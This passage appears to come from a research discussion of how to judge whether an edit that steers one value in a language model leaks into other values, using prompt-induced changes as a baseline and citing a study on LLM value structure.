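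A better yardstick is how the same model's other values change when a prompt changes the target value. Suppose that telling the model to hold benevolence raises benevolence by 1.5 points and universalism by 0.8, and leaves security unchanged. An edit that raises benevolence by 1.0 should then raise universalism by about 0.5. A rise of 0.6 in universalism would be unremarkable, but a rise of 0.5 in security would be leakage that the relationship between the values does not explain. This yardstick may be too lenient, because *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* found that role-play prompts changed more values than edits to internal features did. An edit that affects fewer values than the prompt could therefore be more precise, or it could have changed only part of what the prompt changes. Measuring the target value in free-form answers would help to tell which.
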